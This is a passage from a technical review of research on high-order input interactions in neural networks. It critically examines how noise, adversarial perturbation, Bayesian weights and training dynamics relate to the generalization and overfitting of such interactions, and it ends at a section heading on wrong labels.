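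This calculation is a reference point rather than a prediction, because a network's errors are unlikely to be independent. The "errors" here are changes in the scores caused by perturbing the input, since a network normally returns the same score for the same input. Noise in one patch affects every masked input in which that patch is visible. If the perturbation shifts all the scores equally, the shift cancels out of every effect. If it adds a fixed amount for each visible patch, it changes only the effects of order one.

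In a simple model, the errors on two masked inputs have a correlation of r^d, where d is the number of variables visible in one input and masked in the other. The error variance of an order-k effect is then q(2 − 2r)^k. The errors are independent when r = 0. With r = 0.5, the variance is the same at every order, and with r = 0.9 it falls by a factor of five with each added variable.

Variance therefore need not rise with order. In this model, the rise in the experiments would mean that the changes in score on neighbouring masked inputs have a correlation below 0.5. This would reflect a real property of the network, namely how erratically it responds to partly masked inputs, many of which look unlike anything in its training data. It would not show that specific high-order patterns are fragile. Measuring the correlations directly, or comparing the variance at each order with 2^k, would help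 separate the two explanations.

### Other ways to calculate the effects

The growth in error also depends on how the effects are written. In the ±1 form from the previous section, each coefficient is an average of all 2^n scores with plus and minus signs, so independent errors in the scores give every coefficient the same error variance, q/2^n. Poelwijk and colleagues describe a third form, which averages each interaction over all possible states of the other variables. The table shows the error variance for all three forms with ten variables, calculated from their formulas.

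| Order | AND effect | Averaged over other variables | ±1 coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2q | 0.004q | 0.001q |
| 5 | 32q | q | 0.001q |
| 10 | 1,024q | 1,024q | 0.001q |

The ±1 form reduces the error relative to the effect at low orders, where averaging over the other variables removes most of the error. The last column does not mean that this form makes high-order patterns easy to detect. At order ten, all three forms use the same signed sum of 1,024 scores, and the ±1 form divides it by 1,024. This shrinks the effect as much as the error, so the ratio between them stays the same.

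Park and colleagues saw errors grow in this way in a simulated protein whose true interactions they knew. The protein had five sites with three possible states each and interactions up to the fourth order, and they added a small amount of measurement noise. When they calculated every effect relative to a single reference sequence, much as the AND formula calculates every effect relative to the fully masked input, the errors were larger than those of individual measurements and grew with order. This made high-order interactions seem far more important than they were. When they instead calculated effects relative to the average over all sequences, the errors stayed below those of a single measurement, even at the highest order.

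Errors may grow more slowly in neural networks than in laboratory measurements, because noise in separate measurements is probably closer to independent than the effects of a perturbation that passes through one network. The protein simulation still shows that the choice of reference can make noise alone look like strong high-order interactions.

Park and colleagues then reanalysed 20 experimental datasets. The effects of single sites and pairs, together with a curve for the output scale, explained a median of 96% of the variation and more than 92% in every dataset. Dupic and colleagues object that high-order interactions can matter even if they explain only a small share of the variation. In their simulations, third-order effects had the same total size as the first-order or second-order effects, yet including them only slightly increased the variation explained. Noise can exaggerate high-order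 interactions, but that doesn't mean all of them are noise.

### Noise stability

Part of the claim holds even when every score is exact. The argument comes from the analysis of Boolean functions, which are functions of on-off variables. With the ±1 coding, suppose each variable keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise receives a new random value. The correlation between old and new values is then ρ for a single variable and ρ^k for a product of k variables, because the variables change independently.

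With ρ = 0.9, each variable has a 10% chance of being redrawn but only a 5% chance of switching, since half of the new values match the old ones. The correlation between the values before and after the change is 0.90 for one variable, 0.59 for a product of five and 0.35 for a product of ten. A function's noise stability is the average product of its values before and after the change. It equals the sum of the function's squared coefficients, each multiplied by ρ^k, where k is the coefficient's order. A function that varies mainly at high orders is therefore less stable under random masking, even with no measurement error.

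This result is about coefficients in the ±1 form under random masking, averaged over all masked inputs, so it does not directly describe AND effects on one photograph with slightly altered pixels. The equivalent for a single input is simple. If every variable starts visible and each is masked with a probability of 5%, an AND interaction remains present only if all of its variables stay visible. The probability of this is 95% at order one, 77% at order five and 60% at order ten.

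OR interactions become more stable as their order increases. An OR of one variable disappears 5% of the time, while an OR of ten disappears only if all ten variables are masked at once, which almost never happens. Because AND interactions become less stable as order increases, a single curve that combines the two types at each order cannot show how stable a network's patterns are.

High-order strength can be a misleading measure of instability even when every interaction is an AND. The tolerant detector from the previous section (at least nine of ten patches) has far more high-order strength than the strict one (all ten), yet under 5% masking it still responds 91% of the time, compared with 60% for the strict one. The tolerant detector's interactions are individually fragile, but masking one patch removes nine order-nine effects of +1 and the order-ten effect of −9, which cancel exactly.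 High-order strength misses this cancellation because it adds up absolute effects.

### Adversarial attacks

The idea that high-order interactions are fragile predates the variance theorem. Ren, Zhang and colleagues studied it in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), using the older multi-order interaction, which measures how much two variables affect each other when m other variables are visible. They attacked six image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and one network for 3D objects. The attacks changed each pixel in small steps, by at most 32 on a scale of 255, and the researchers adjusted the attack strength to be similar across images.

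The attacks mostly reduced interactions measured with many other variables visible. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, interactions changed little when fewer than half of the other variables were visible, but with 95% visible, the average interaction fell from 0.01 to −0.059. The error growth described on the previous pages does not explain this result, because this measure combines only four scores at a time at every order.

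Two other features of the measure complicate the result. First, the attack targets the complete image. When only 5% of the image is visible, most of the perturbation is masked too, which limits how much it can change the score. Ren and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of high orders to the larger amount of perturbed context. Second, a pair's interaction with eight other variables visible equals the sum of the AND effects of every set that contains the pair and none, some or all of those eight, so it includes effects from order two to order ten. A large change in the multi-order interaction at a high order could therefore come from many small changes in low-order AND interactions.

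The 2021 experiments also tested a possible remedy, in which the researchers randomly removed pixels from successful attack images and filled the gaps with the average of the surrounding pixels. They argue that this mainly damages high-order interactions. Removing 30% of the pixels restored the correct answer for 44% to 56% of the images, depending on the network. Masking a single square that covered a quarter of the image restored it for only 7% to 11%. However, replacing scattered pixels with local averages also smooths away part of the perturbation, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from damaging high-order interactions.

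In networks trained on adversarial examples, low-order and middle-order interactions accounted for more of the attack's effect, and high-order interactions were more robust than in ordinary networks. The fragility of interactions of a given order can therefore depend on how the network was trained.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. To make a prediction, it draws several sets of weights and averages the resulting probabilities. Ren and colleagues (2023) argue that this randomness makes high-order interactions harder to learn, because their effects fluctuate whenever the weights change.

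Their argument begins by replacing the Bayesian network's random weights with a more convenient kind of noise. They added noise to the inputs and early layers of an ordinary network, and adjusted it until the network's internal values had nearly the same distribution as the Bayesian network's. In four tests, a standard measure of the distance between the two distributions was between 0.06 and 0.16, compared with 4.5 to 21.4 for a crude alternative that gave all internal values the same mean and variance.

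They then treated learning as linear regression, with each interaction as a separate input whose presence varies with the noise. Under this model, the learned strength of an interaction is proportional to the mean of its presence divided by the variance, so unstable interactions receive less weight. The proof assumes that interactions fluctuate independently, which is doubtful for interactions that share variables, especially for a set and its subsets.

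The experiments compared Bayesian and ordinary networks in three ways. In the first, the ordinary network used the average weights of a trained Bayesian one. In the second, the researchers added random variation to the weights of a trained ordinary network. In the third, they trained both kinds separately and compared them at equal training accuracy. The Bayesian networks had weaker high-order interactions.

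Each Bayesian result was an average over ten sampled networks, while each ordinary result came from one. Averaging tends to smooth the output, which alone could weaken high-order interactions. A comparison with the average of ten separately trained ordinary networks would show how much of the difference comes from learning with uncertain weights. Ren and colleagues also note that a Bayesian network can still learn complex interactions when the task requires them, by reducing the uncertainty of its weights. Random weights therefore make high-order interactions harder to learn, but this does not show whether the missing interactions would have helped or harmed predictions on new data.

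## Do high-order interactions carry over to new data?

Instability could explain why high-order interactions generalize poorly, but it does not show that they do. Quanshi Zhang's group has tested their generalization directly in two ways. The Jaccard test compares one network's average interactions on training samples with its average interactions on test samples. The baseline-model test compares two networks trained on different data. In both tests, agreement falls as order rises. Overfitting's share of that fall is harder to determine, because rare patterns and random differences between networks can also lower agreement at higher orders.

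### The Jaccard test

Zhou and colleagues ran the first version. For each category and each order, they averaged the effect of every set over the training samples and again over the test samples, which gave two lists with one entry per set. They then split each entry into a positive part and a negative part, so that all the numbers are zero or above, and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two lists:

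similarity = Σ min(a_i, b_i) / Σ max(a_i, b_i),

where a_i and b_i are matching entries in the training and test lists. The result is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when no set has an average effect of the same sign in both.

Suppose an order has only two sets, with average effects of 0.6 and −0.2 in training and 0.4 and 0.1 in testing. After the split, the training list is (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2) and the test list is (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0), with the positive parts first. The smaller values at each position add up to 0.4 and the larger ones to 0.9, so the similarity is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If the second set's effect had also been −0.2 in testing, the similarity would have been 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

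Zhou and colleagues applied the test to fully connected networks for tables of census and TV news data, and to AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 for handwritten digits. Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated it with LeNet on digits, VGG-11 on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and VGG-13 on bird photographs and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They used only the first ten categories of each dataset to save computing time. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples*, added BERT-Tiny, a small language model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. In all three papers, similarity fell as order rose.

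The result is easiest to interpret for tables, because each entry in the lists refers to a fixed set of input variables, and a variable in a census table is the same column for every person. In a photograph, each variable is a patch at a fixed position, which may show a beak in one picture and sky in the next. One central patch will often show part of the bird in both pictures, but five patches will rarely show the same five parts.

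### Rare patterns and averaging

Patterns with more parts also tend to occur less often, even when the network has learned something real. Suppose that each part of a pattern appears in half of all images, independently of the others. A one-part pattern is then present in 50% of images and a five-part pattern in about 3%. With 100 training and 100 test images, the expected similarity between the two sets would be about 0.89 for a large group of one-part patterns and about 0.5 for a large group of five-part patterns. Each pattern is equally likely to appear in a training image and a test image, so the lower similarity for five-part patterns comes entirely from sampling.

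Larger samples would help. With 1,000 images on each side, the five-part patterns would score about 0.8. But Ren and colleagues reported 35 to 40 seconds per input for their networks, and at that speed ten categories of this size would take more than a week on one machine.

The lowest plausible score is above zero. If every average were pure noise of equal size in both lists, about half of the sets would have the same sign by chance, and the similarity would be close to 0.17. This floor is the same at every order, but scores vary more around it when there are fewer sets. Order five has hundreds of sets over which chance differences can average out, while order ten has only one AND and one OR interaction, so a single change of sign can alter its score drastically.

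A simple control is to split the test samples into two halves and compare them. The network trained on neither half, so a decline in their similarity with order could not reflect a difference between training and test data. Only a steeper decline between training and test samples would be evidence of such a difference. None of the three papers appears to report this comparison.

### The baseline-model test

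He et al. proposed a different test because searching many test samples for one particular interaction takes a lot of computation, especially in text. They train a second network, the baseline model, on the test samples, then compute its interactions and those of the network under study, the target model, on the same input. An interaction in the target model counts as generalizable if its effect has the same sign in both networks and an absolute value above the threshold τ in both. The test classifies each interaction on each input separately, which avoids averaging over images whose patches show different things.

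In 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the test to VGG-16, an image network. They split the Tiny-ImageNet training set in half, trained the target model on one half and used the other as test data for the baseline model. At each order, they divided the total effect of the shared interactions by the total effect of all the target model's salient interactions, so stronger interactions count for more.

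After 256 passes through the training data, more than 70% of the first-order effect was generalizable, compared with 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. The positive effect, which raises the score of the correct class, was also more generalizable than the negative effect (42.7% versus 31.6%).

These figures are shares of the effect at each order, not amounts, so they are compatible with the view of Cheng and colleagues that most non-generalizable interactions have middle orders. If the network has little total interaction strength at the highest orders, the share that fails to generalize can keep rising with order while the amount falls. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their theory describes only a general trend and cannot predict whether a particular interaction will generalize. The same caution applies to the VGG-16 result, where about a third of the sixth-order effect passed the test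 and up to 30% of the first-order effect failed it.

Calling the shared interactions "generalizable" assumes, as He and colleagues state, that the baseline model captures the patterns of the test data. Zhang and colleagues go further and treat every interaction in the baseline model as one that generalizes to that data. But the baseline model can overfit its own half of the images just as the target model can. In the 2026 experiment, the two networks had the same architecture and learned from halves of the same dataset, so their roles were interchangeable. If the experimenters had swapped them, they would have counted the baseline model's unshared interactions as failures to generalize rather than as real patterns of the test data.

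### Sharing between language models

Zhang and colleagues also compared two pairs of language models: Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They gave both models in a pair the same prompt and explained the same next token, one to which both models assigned the highest probability. An AND interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign. Sharing was highest at orders one and two. Interactions of orders eight to ten were so rare that Zhang and colleagues draw no strong conclusions about them.

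Two features of the design may increase how much the models share. Choosing tokens on which the models already agree leaves out the cases where their reasoning probably differs most. The extraction method, from *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), is also designed to find interactions that different models have in common, which it does by adjusting how each score divides into AND and OR parts. If Zhang and colleagues used the complete method, analysing the models separately would probably show less sharing.

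The training data of different language models also overlaps, so this comparison has no clear equivalent of unseen data. Two models that have memorized the same famous quotation could share a high-order interaction among its words, even if that interaction doesn't generalize to new text.

### Transfer between samples

An interaction can also recur across inputs within a single network. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) examined this on models of motorbikes, using PointNet, a network for 3D shapes. Zhang and colleagues extended the approach in 2026, labelling nine parts, such as the seat and the front wheel, on each of 100 motorbikes. They also labelled nine parts on each of 50 photographs of people wearing glasses, which a ResNet-50 had learned to recognise. Because each variable is a named part, the same set of variables refers to the same parts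 in every sample, which solves the problem of shifting patches.

They then listed the 100 interactions that were salient most often in each category. On average, the list covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a photograph and 68.7% of those in a motorbike. A random 100 of the 1,022 AND and OR interactions possible with nine parts would cover about 10%, so many interactions clearly recur.

This result is less informative about order. Nine parts form nine sets of order one and 36 of order two, which makes 90 interactions when AND and OR are counted separately. A list of 100 can therefore hold every first-order and second-order interaction, plus ten others. If most salient interactions had low orders, coverage would be high even if no high-order interaction appeared twice. Measuring coverage separately for each order would settle this, preferably with a list drawn from one half of the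 samples and tested on the other. The measure also doesn't account for sign, so an interaction counts as covered even if it raises the score in one sample and lowers it in another.

### Agreement by chance

Two networks can agree on an interaction by chance in the baseline-model test, with a probability that depends on the interaction's order. If the baseline model's salient interactions were spread randomly over the sets of a given order, the probability of a match would be the fraction of those sets that are salient times the fraction of salient ones with the matching sign.

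Suppose that eight of the ten first-order sets are salient in the baseline model, but only 20 of the 210 sixth-order sets, and that half of the effects at each order are positive. The chance of a match is then 40% at order one and about 5% at order six. (Zhang and colleagues do not give these counts for the VGG-16 experiment, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

| | Order one | Order six |
|---|---|---|
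| Share of effect that was generalizable | about 70% | 32.75% |
| Chance of a match in the example | 40% | about 5% |
| Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible | 50% | 29% |
| Agreement divided by chance | 1.75 | 6.9 |

The third row is the observed figure minus the chance level, divided by the largest value that difference could take. On this measure, low-order interactions still do better, but their lead shrinks from about 37 percentage points to 21. The last row reverses the ranking because sixth-order agreement is much further above chance in relative terms. Either way, a third of the sixth-order effect is far more than chance would produce in this example, so it would be wrong to dismiss these interactions as noise.

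Accidental matches would become common again at order nine if a few interactions there were salient, because order nine has only ten sets, like order one. Percentages at orders nine and ten are therefore unreliable, both because there are few interactions and because the chance level is high.

The difference between positive and negative effects may have a similar cause. When a network classifies an image correctly, its positive effects usually add up to more than its negative ones. If 57.5% of the baseline model's salient interactions were positive, a positive interaction would be 1.35 times as likely as a negative one to be matched by chance, which is also the ratio of 42.7% to 31.6%. A modest imbalance of signs would therefore be enough to produce the difference, though this does not show that the difference is accidental.

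Researchers could estimate the chance level by shuffling the names of the baseline model's input variables and recounting the matches. Shuffling keeps the number, signs and strengths of the salient interactions at each order, but removes any reason for particular sets of variables to match. Averaging the matches at each order over many shuffles would give a separate chance level for each order.

Weak interactions are also at a disadvantage, as they were in the experiment on sign changes. Suppose an interaction typically has 1.2 times the threshold strength, and random differences between networks have a standard deviation of half the threshold. Its strength in the baseline model would then fall below the threshold about 34% of the time, while an interaction with three times the threshold strength would almost never fall below it. Here too, a fair comparison would need high-order and low-order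 interactions of similar strength.

### Disagreement without overfitting

Even when two networks' interactions agree well above chance, the agreement doesn't explain why the rest differ. Two networks can learn different cues that both work on new data. If a bird's wing pattern and tail shape are each enough to identify the species, one network may rely on the wing and the other on the tail. Each network would then lack the other's interaction, although both interactions would help on unseen photographs.

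Two sets of interactions extracted from the same network can disagree. Chen and colleagues extracted interactions twice from the same BERT model on the same sentence, changing only the starting values of the parameters that divide the score between AND and OR interactions. The 100 strongest interactions from the two runs overlapped by only 21%. Many of those 100 are probably weak effects whose ranking is mostly arbitrary, but the five strongest also differed. A test that compares interactions extracted separately from two networks would count this as disagreement between the networks.

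A network's random initialization affects which test samples have high-order interactions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues calculated the average order of each test sample's interactions, weighted by strength, and called samples with a high average "confusing". They trained image networks on the same CIFAR-10 photographs from different initial parameters. The networks had similar accuracy, but their confusing samples were almost entirely different.

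Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also separated the influence of the early layers from that of the training data. One pair of ResNet-56 networks had different early layers but were trained on the same photographs. Another pair had the same early layers, but each network was trained on a separate set of 1,000 photographs. The confusing samples were more similar in the pair with the same early layers. BERT-Tiny gave a similar result with 2,000 sentences in each set. For the image networks, sharing only the first layer was enough to produce similar confusing samples.

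If the training data matter less than the early layers, much of the disagreement in the baseline-model test could come from initialization. This explanation is uncertain because two networks can have the same average order on a photograph while using entirely different interactions. The shared layers also came from already trained networks, so they contained learned features as well as the effects of random initialization.

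Masking patches inside the network could also explain part of the result. Zhang, Lin and colleagues masked patches after the first activation layer in image networks other than VGG. If Zhang, Cheng and colleagues did the same, only networks that shared a first layer received identical masked inputs. The same problem could affect any comparison of separately trained image networks that masks internal features, including the VGG-16 test.

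### The missing control

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure shared interactions at each order while changing one factor at a time. The table lists these comparisons and the nearest published result for each.

| Comparison | New source of disagreement | Nearest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, extracted twice | The optimiser's starting point | Chen and colleagues: 21% overlap on one sentence, not divided by order |
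| Same training data, different random seeds | Initialization and the order of training examples | Zhang, Cheng and colleagues: average order per sample, not shared interactions |
| Different training data, different random seeds | The particular training examples | Zhang and colleagues: over 70% at order one, 32.75% at order six |
| Shuffled variable names | All real correspondence removed | None found |

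The second comparison is the most important. It requires training only one more network on the target model's half of Tiny-ImageNet, with a different random seed. No study in this line of work appears to have run it and reported the shared interactions at each order.

If the two networks trained on the same half also shared about a third of their sixth-order effect, the low figure in the baseline-model test would not be evidence of overfitting, because changing the training images would have made no difference. Each network could still have memorized its images in its own way, but this comparison would not detect that. If they shared 60% instead, the gap of about 27 percentage points would estimate how much of the sixth-order effect depends on the particular training images. Repeating the comparison at order one would show whether that dependence increases with order.

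## Do high-order interactions appear when overfitting begins?

In 2024, Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested the link between high order and overfitting by tracking when high-order interactions appear during training. They found two phases. A network first loses its middle-order and high-order interactions, then gains interactions of steadily rising order. The second phase begins at about the time the loss gap starts to grow. This pattern recurs across many networks, but it is weak evidence that the new interactions are overfitted, partly because the loss gap can grow while predictions improve.

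### Two phases

Before training, a network's parameters are random and its interaction strength has a spindle-shaped distribution, with most of it at the middle orders and little at either end. The distribution would look the same if every set had a random effect. In the first phase of training, strength at the middle and high orders shrinks towards zero, while strength at the low orders grows. By the end of this phase, most networks have only interactions of the lowest orders. In the second phase, strength spreads upwards again, at first to slightly higher orders and later, in some networks, to the middle and high ones.

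Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained LeNet, AlexNet and three versions of VGG on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, bird photographs and Tiny-ImageNet. They also trained two BERT models to judge film reviews and DGCNN, a network for 3D point clouds, to recognise objects. Training lasted 512 epochs (passes through the training data). From each input, they sampled ten patches, tokens or clusters of points as input variables. Both phases appeared in all these networks.

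Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment on similar networks, mostly trained for 256 epochs, and computed interactions on 50 test samples per network. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had used plain sums, but Ren and colleagues divided the strength at each order by the average over all orders to remove the effect of output values growing during training. The phases appear with both measures, so the second phase is not just a by-product of larger outputs. Ren and colleagues report no error bars, so it is unclear how much the timing of the phases varies between training runs.

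In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found the two phases again in a VGG-16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet for 256 epochs. They used 200 validation images, one from each category, whereas Ren and colleagues had trained on only 50 of the categories. After eight epochs, most of the interaction strength was at orders one and two. The finding extends the earlier result to a harder task, but the same group obtained it using largely the same method.

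### The boundary between the phases

The second phase coincides with the growth of the loss gap partly by definition, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues set the boundary between the two phases at the epoch when the gap began to increase. The measurements could still have contradicted the claim that high-order strength is low just before this epoch and rises after it, but they supported it for most networks. The paper does not report how many epochs separated the rise in high-order strength from the start of the gap's growth.

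A stricter test would use only the interactions to set the boundary, for example at the epoch where their average order is lowest, and compare it with the epoch when the gap starts to grow. This comparison would be most informative across networks that start to overfit at very different times. The 2026 paper does not provide such a test, because it describes changes before and during an "overfitting phase" without giving a rule for when that phase starts.

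Some alignment is likely in any case. An untrained network performs about equally badly on training and test data, so the loss gap starts near zero and widens as the network fits its training examples more closely. Many other properties of a network also change steadily from that point on.

Ren and colleagues also increased overfitting by assigning random labels to 1% of the digit and CIFAR-10 training images and 5% of the bird photographs. In the networks trained on these images, fitting wrong labels may account for part of the growth in both the loss gap and high-order strength. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the phases also appeared in the networks for film reviews and 3D shapes, whose training data had no added label noise.

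### Why low orders come first

Ren and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the second phase. They treat training as a regression in which the network fits a fixed set of interaction effects while random noise disturbs them. The noise represents the randomness of the network's parameters, which is large early in training and gradually shrinks.

The data for this regression are the 2^n masked versions of one input. The target for each is the score that the fully trained network gives it. The regression predicts this score by adding the effects w_T of all sets T whose variables are visible. In the noiseless version, each effect has a trigger that equals 1 when the whole set is visible and 0 otherwise. The proof adds noise with variance 2^|T|·σ² to each trigger, so the variance doubles with each additional variable. Averaged over the noise, the quantity to minimise is

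average over S of (y_S − Σ over T ⊆ S of w_T)² + σ² · Σ over T of 2^|T| · w_T²,

where y_S is the target when only the variables in S are visible. The first part is smallest when the effects match those of the fully trained network. The second part is a penalty on large effects, and it doubles with each order. Statisticians know this kind of penalty as ridge regression.

The solution is simple for one interaction on its own. Suppose its true effect is 1, its order is k, and all other effects are fixed at zero. Its variables are all visible in one out of every 2^k masked inputs, so the quantity to minimise is (1 − w)²/2^k + 2^k·σ²·w². The minimum is at

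w = 1/(1 + 4^k·σ²).

With σ² = 0.01, the learned effect is 0.96 at order one, 0.61 at order three and 0.09 at order five. With σ² = 0.0001, it is 0.91 at order five but only 0.13 at order eight. Lower-order interactions therefore approach full strength before higher-order ones as the noise decreases.

When many effects can vary at once, each solution depends on the others. Ren and colleagues derive a general formula that multiplies the final effects by a matrix with one row per set. They prove that rows for sets of the same order have the same size. They also state that rows for lower orders are larger, though less so as the noise fades, and support this by calculating the ratios for several numbers of variables. They explain the first phase less formally, as the time in which the random initial interactions move towards the solution for large noise.

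To test the theory, Ren and colleagues took the salient interactions of each fully trained network as the true effects, predicted the distribution over orders at different noise levels, and compared it with the real distribution at several epochs. The predictions matched closely, with noise levels that fell as training went on. However, they chose the noise level at each epoch to give the best match, and they acknowledge that they do not know exactly how it relates to the progress of training. With zero noise, the formula returns the final network's interactions, so it can always match the end of training. The test still provides some evidence for the theory, because one adjustable number has to reproduce the relative strength of ten orders.

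### What the proof assumes

The regression uses masked inputs, and few of them show a high-order set in full. This would weaken the learned effects of high-order interactions even if the noise had the same variance at every order. The learned effect of a single interaction of order k would then be 1/(1 + 2^k·σ²). With σ² = 0.01, that is 0.98 at order one, 0.76 at order five and 0.09 at order ten. Ordinary training uses complete inputs, such as whole photographs in which every set of patches is visible, so this part of the explanation has no direct counterpart in the training data.

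The form of the noise matters even more. Independent noise in the output scores gives an order-k effect a noise variance of 2^k·σ², whatever the size of the effect. Ren and colleagues divide by the effect w to express this as noise in the trigger, so the trigger's variance should be 2^k·σ²/w², but their assumption leaves out the division by w².

If the division were kept, w² would cancel from the penalty. The noise would then add the same amount to the error whatever the effects were, so the best solution would be the true effects at every noise level. The theory therefore suppresses high orders only because it assumes that the noise grows in proportion to the learned effect. That assumption may describe noisy parameters reasonably well, but it does not follow from the calculation that introduces the noise.

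Like the argument about Bayesian networks, the proof assumes that the noise is independent across interactions. But if the output scores have independent noise, the noise in the effects of {1} and {1, 2} has a correlation of about −0.71, because both effects include the same two scores with opposite signs.

The theory takes the interactions of the fully trained network as given. It describes the sequence in which they appear but does not explain why some have high orders or identify which are overfitted. Ren and colleagues say that the final interactions probably include overfitted ones, but the formula does not use this information, so it would predict the same sequence for a network whose high-order interactions were all correct.

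### The detour through low orders

The formula also predicts that a network will temporarily substitute low-order effects for a high-order one. The table gives the formula's solution for two input variables when the only true effect is an AND interaction between them with a value of 1.

| Noise variance σ² | Effect of each single variable | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
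| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

As the noise falls, the single-variable effects grow and then disappear, although neither variable has any effect alone in the true pattern.

This resembles what Zhou and colleagues saw in their small network, which built lower-order substitutes for a high-order AND pattern and later removed them.

Lower-order substitutes reduce the error before the network has learned the full pattern. For an AND of two variables, single-variable effects can account for 67% of the variation in the output. For an AND of eight, they can account for only 3%, but effects up to order four can together account for 64%. A mixture of low-order and middle-order effects therefore approximates a high-order pattern fairly well.

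Zhou and colleagues conclude that high-order interactions are less likely to generalize. Their experiment does not support this, because the network trained on all 1,024 possible inputs, leaving no unseen data to test generalization. The high-order interaction was also the correct answer, and the low-order ones were errors that the network later fixed, so the network was least accurate when its interactions were low-order.

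In real networks, some low-order interactions at the end of the first phase may be substitutes of this kind. They could still recur in test data, because a rough approximation can work equally well on training and test examples. They would count as generalizable under the baseline-model test even if a more accurate high-order interaction later replaced them.

### Other evidence that simple patterns come first

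Liu and colleagues measured how early real networks learn interactions of each order. They trained AlexNet, VGG-11 and two ResNets on images, and fully connected networks on tabular census and TV news data. At each epoch, they computed the Jaccard similarity between the network's current interactions and its final ones. Low-order interactions resembled their final form earlier than high-order ones.

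They think this happens because low-order interactions give the network a more consistent signal. For each set of variables, they divided the size of its average effect within a category by the effect's standard deviation across samples. An interaction with an average effect of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would score 2, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.8 would score 0.5. Low-order interactions usually had higher scores throughout training.

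The similarity measure may make high-order interactions seem to emerge later than they do. If their effects fluctuate from one epoch to the next, their similarity to the final epoch will stay low until training is nearly over, even if the network learned the underlying patterns much earlier. Comparing two epochs near the end of training would show how high the similarity could reasonably get at each order.

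Independent research also finds that networks learn simple things first, although studies define "simple" differently. According to Liu and colleagues, Mangalam and Prabhu found that networks begin with examples that shallow models, such as random forests, can classify. Xu and colleagues found that networks learn low-frequency components, which are robust to noise, before high-frequency ones. Liu and colleagues interpret both results as the early learning of low-order interactions, but this is a conjecture because the experiments did not measure interaction order.

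Two other studies use a notion of complexity closer to interaction order. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity*, found that networks first use simple statistics of their data, such as averages and pairwise correlations, and later more complex ones. Belrose and colleagues (2024) found further evidence for this sequence in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*.

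Interactions describe how the network responds to masking, but they are related to these statistics of the data. A classifier that uses only the differences between class averages can be linear, and its raw scores then have only order-one interactions. A classifier that also uses how pairs of variables correlate within each class can be quadratic, with interactions up to order two. Learning averages before correlations would therefore raise the interaction order from one to two, much like the start of the second phase.

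This comparison does not favour an overfitting explanation. Photographs can have real three-way correlations, and a network that begins to use them may make better predictions. If networks learn simple patterns first, they will learn complex patterns late, whether those patterns are correct or spurious. Some networks even begin to generalize only long after they have fitted their training data.

### From timing to overfitting

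Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase, so the growing loss gap does not mean predictions are getting worse. For example, if the training loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2 while the test loss falls from 1.1 to 0.8, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.6 even though the network has improved on both datasets.

Test loss can rise even when the network makes no more mistakes. Suppose a network already misclassifies a photograph, and further training lowers the probability it assigns to the correct class from 0.1 to 0.001. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 2.3 to 6.9 for this photograph. The network is more overconfident, which is a fault, but its accuracy is unchanged.

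The 2026 results also suggest that the second phase adds high-order interactions that generalize. After 256 epochs, the target and baseline models of Zhang and colleagues shared 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. At epoch eight, interactions above the lowest orders were much weaker. If the total sixth-order effect more than tripled between these two points, the shared part must have grown, even if the models shared the whole effect at epoch eight. Some of this sharing could be due to chance, but overfitting is unlikely to explain all of the rise in high-order strength.

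Another reason for caution is that both studies measured interactions on images the networks had not trained on. Ren and colleagues used test samples, and the 2026 study used validation images. If the second phase came mainly from memorizing individual training images, high-order strength should grow more on those images than on unseen ones. Neither paper reports this comparison, which would require no new training.

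Zhang, Lin and colleagues also want to identify when overfitting starts for each sample. The loss gap cannot confirm this timing, because it is a single number for a whole dataset. High-order interactions might appear early for a sample either because the network has begun to memorize something or because recognising that sample correctly requires combining several parts.

Changing the size of the training set would help separate overfitting from the normal course of learning. A larger set usually delays the growth of the loss gap. If overfitting causes the rise in high-order strength, that rise should also come later, measured in training steps rather than epochs. If it comes at the same step for every set size, its alignment with the loss gap is probably a coincidence.

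Training on new examples at every step would be a more decisive test. A program could generate artificial images for this, so the network would never see the same image twice and the training and test losses would stay almost equal. Any high-order interactions that still appeared could not result from memorizing particular examples. If they appeared only when the researchers reused a small set of images, the case for linking them to overfitting would be much stronger.

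## What do networks encode when they fit noise?

Researchers can make a network memorize training samples by mislabeling them. If a picture of a 7 is labeled as a 1, the network can't learn that label from other pictures of 7s, so it has to rely on something peculiar to that picture. Quanshi Zhang's group has trained networks with many wrong labels and with very few, and also added noise to trained networks and their inputs. These experiments link noise to middle-order and high-order interactions. They are better evidence of how networks handle memorized samples than of whether any particular high-order interaction comes from memorization.

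### Networks trained with wrong labels

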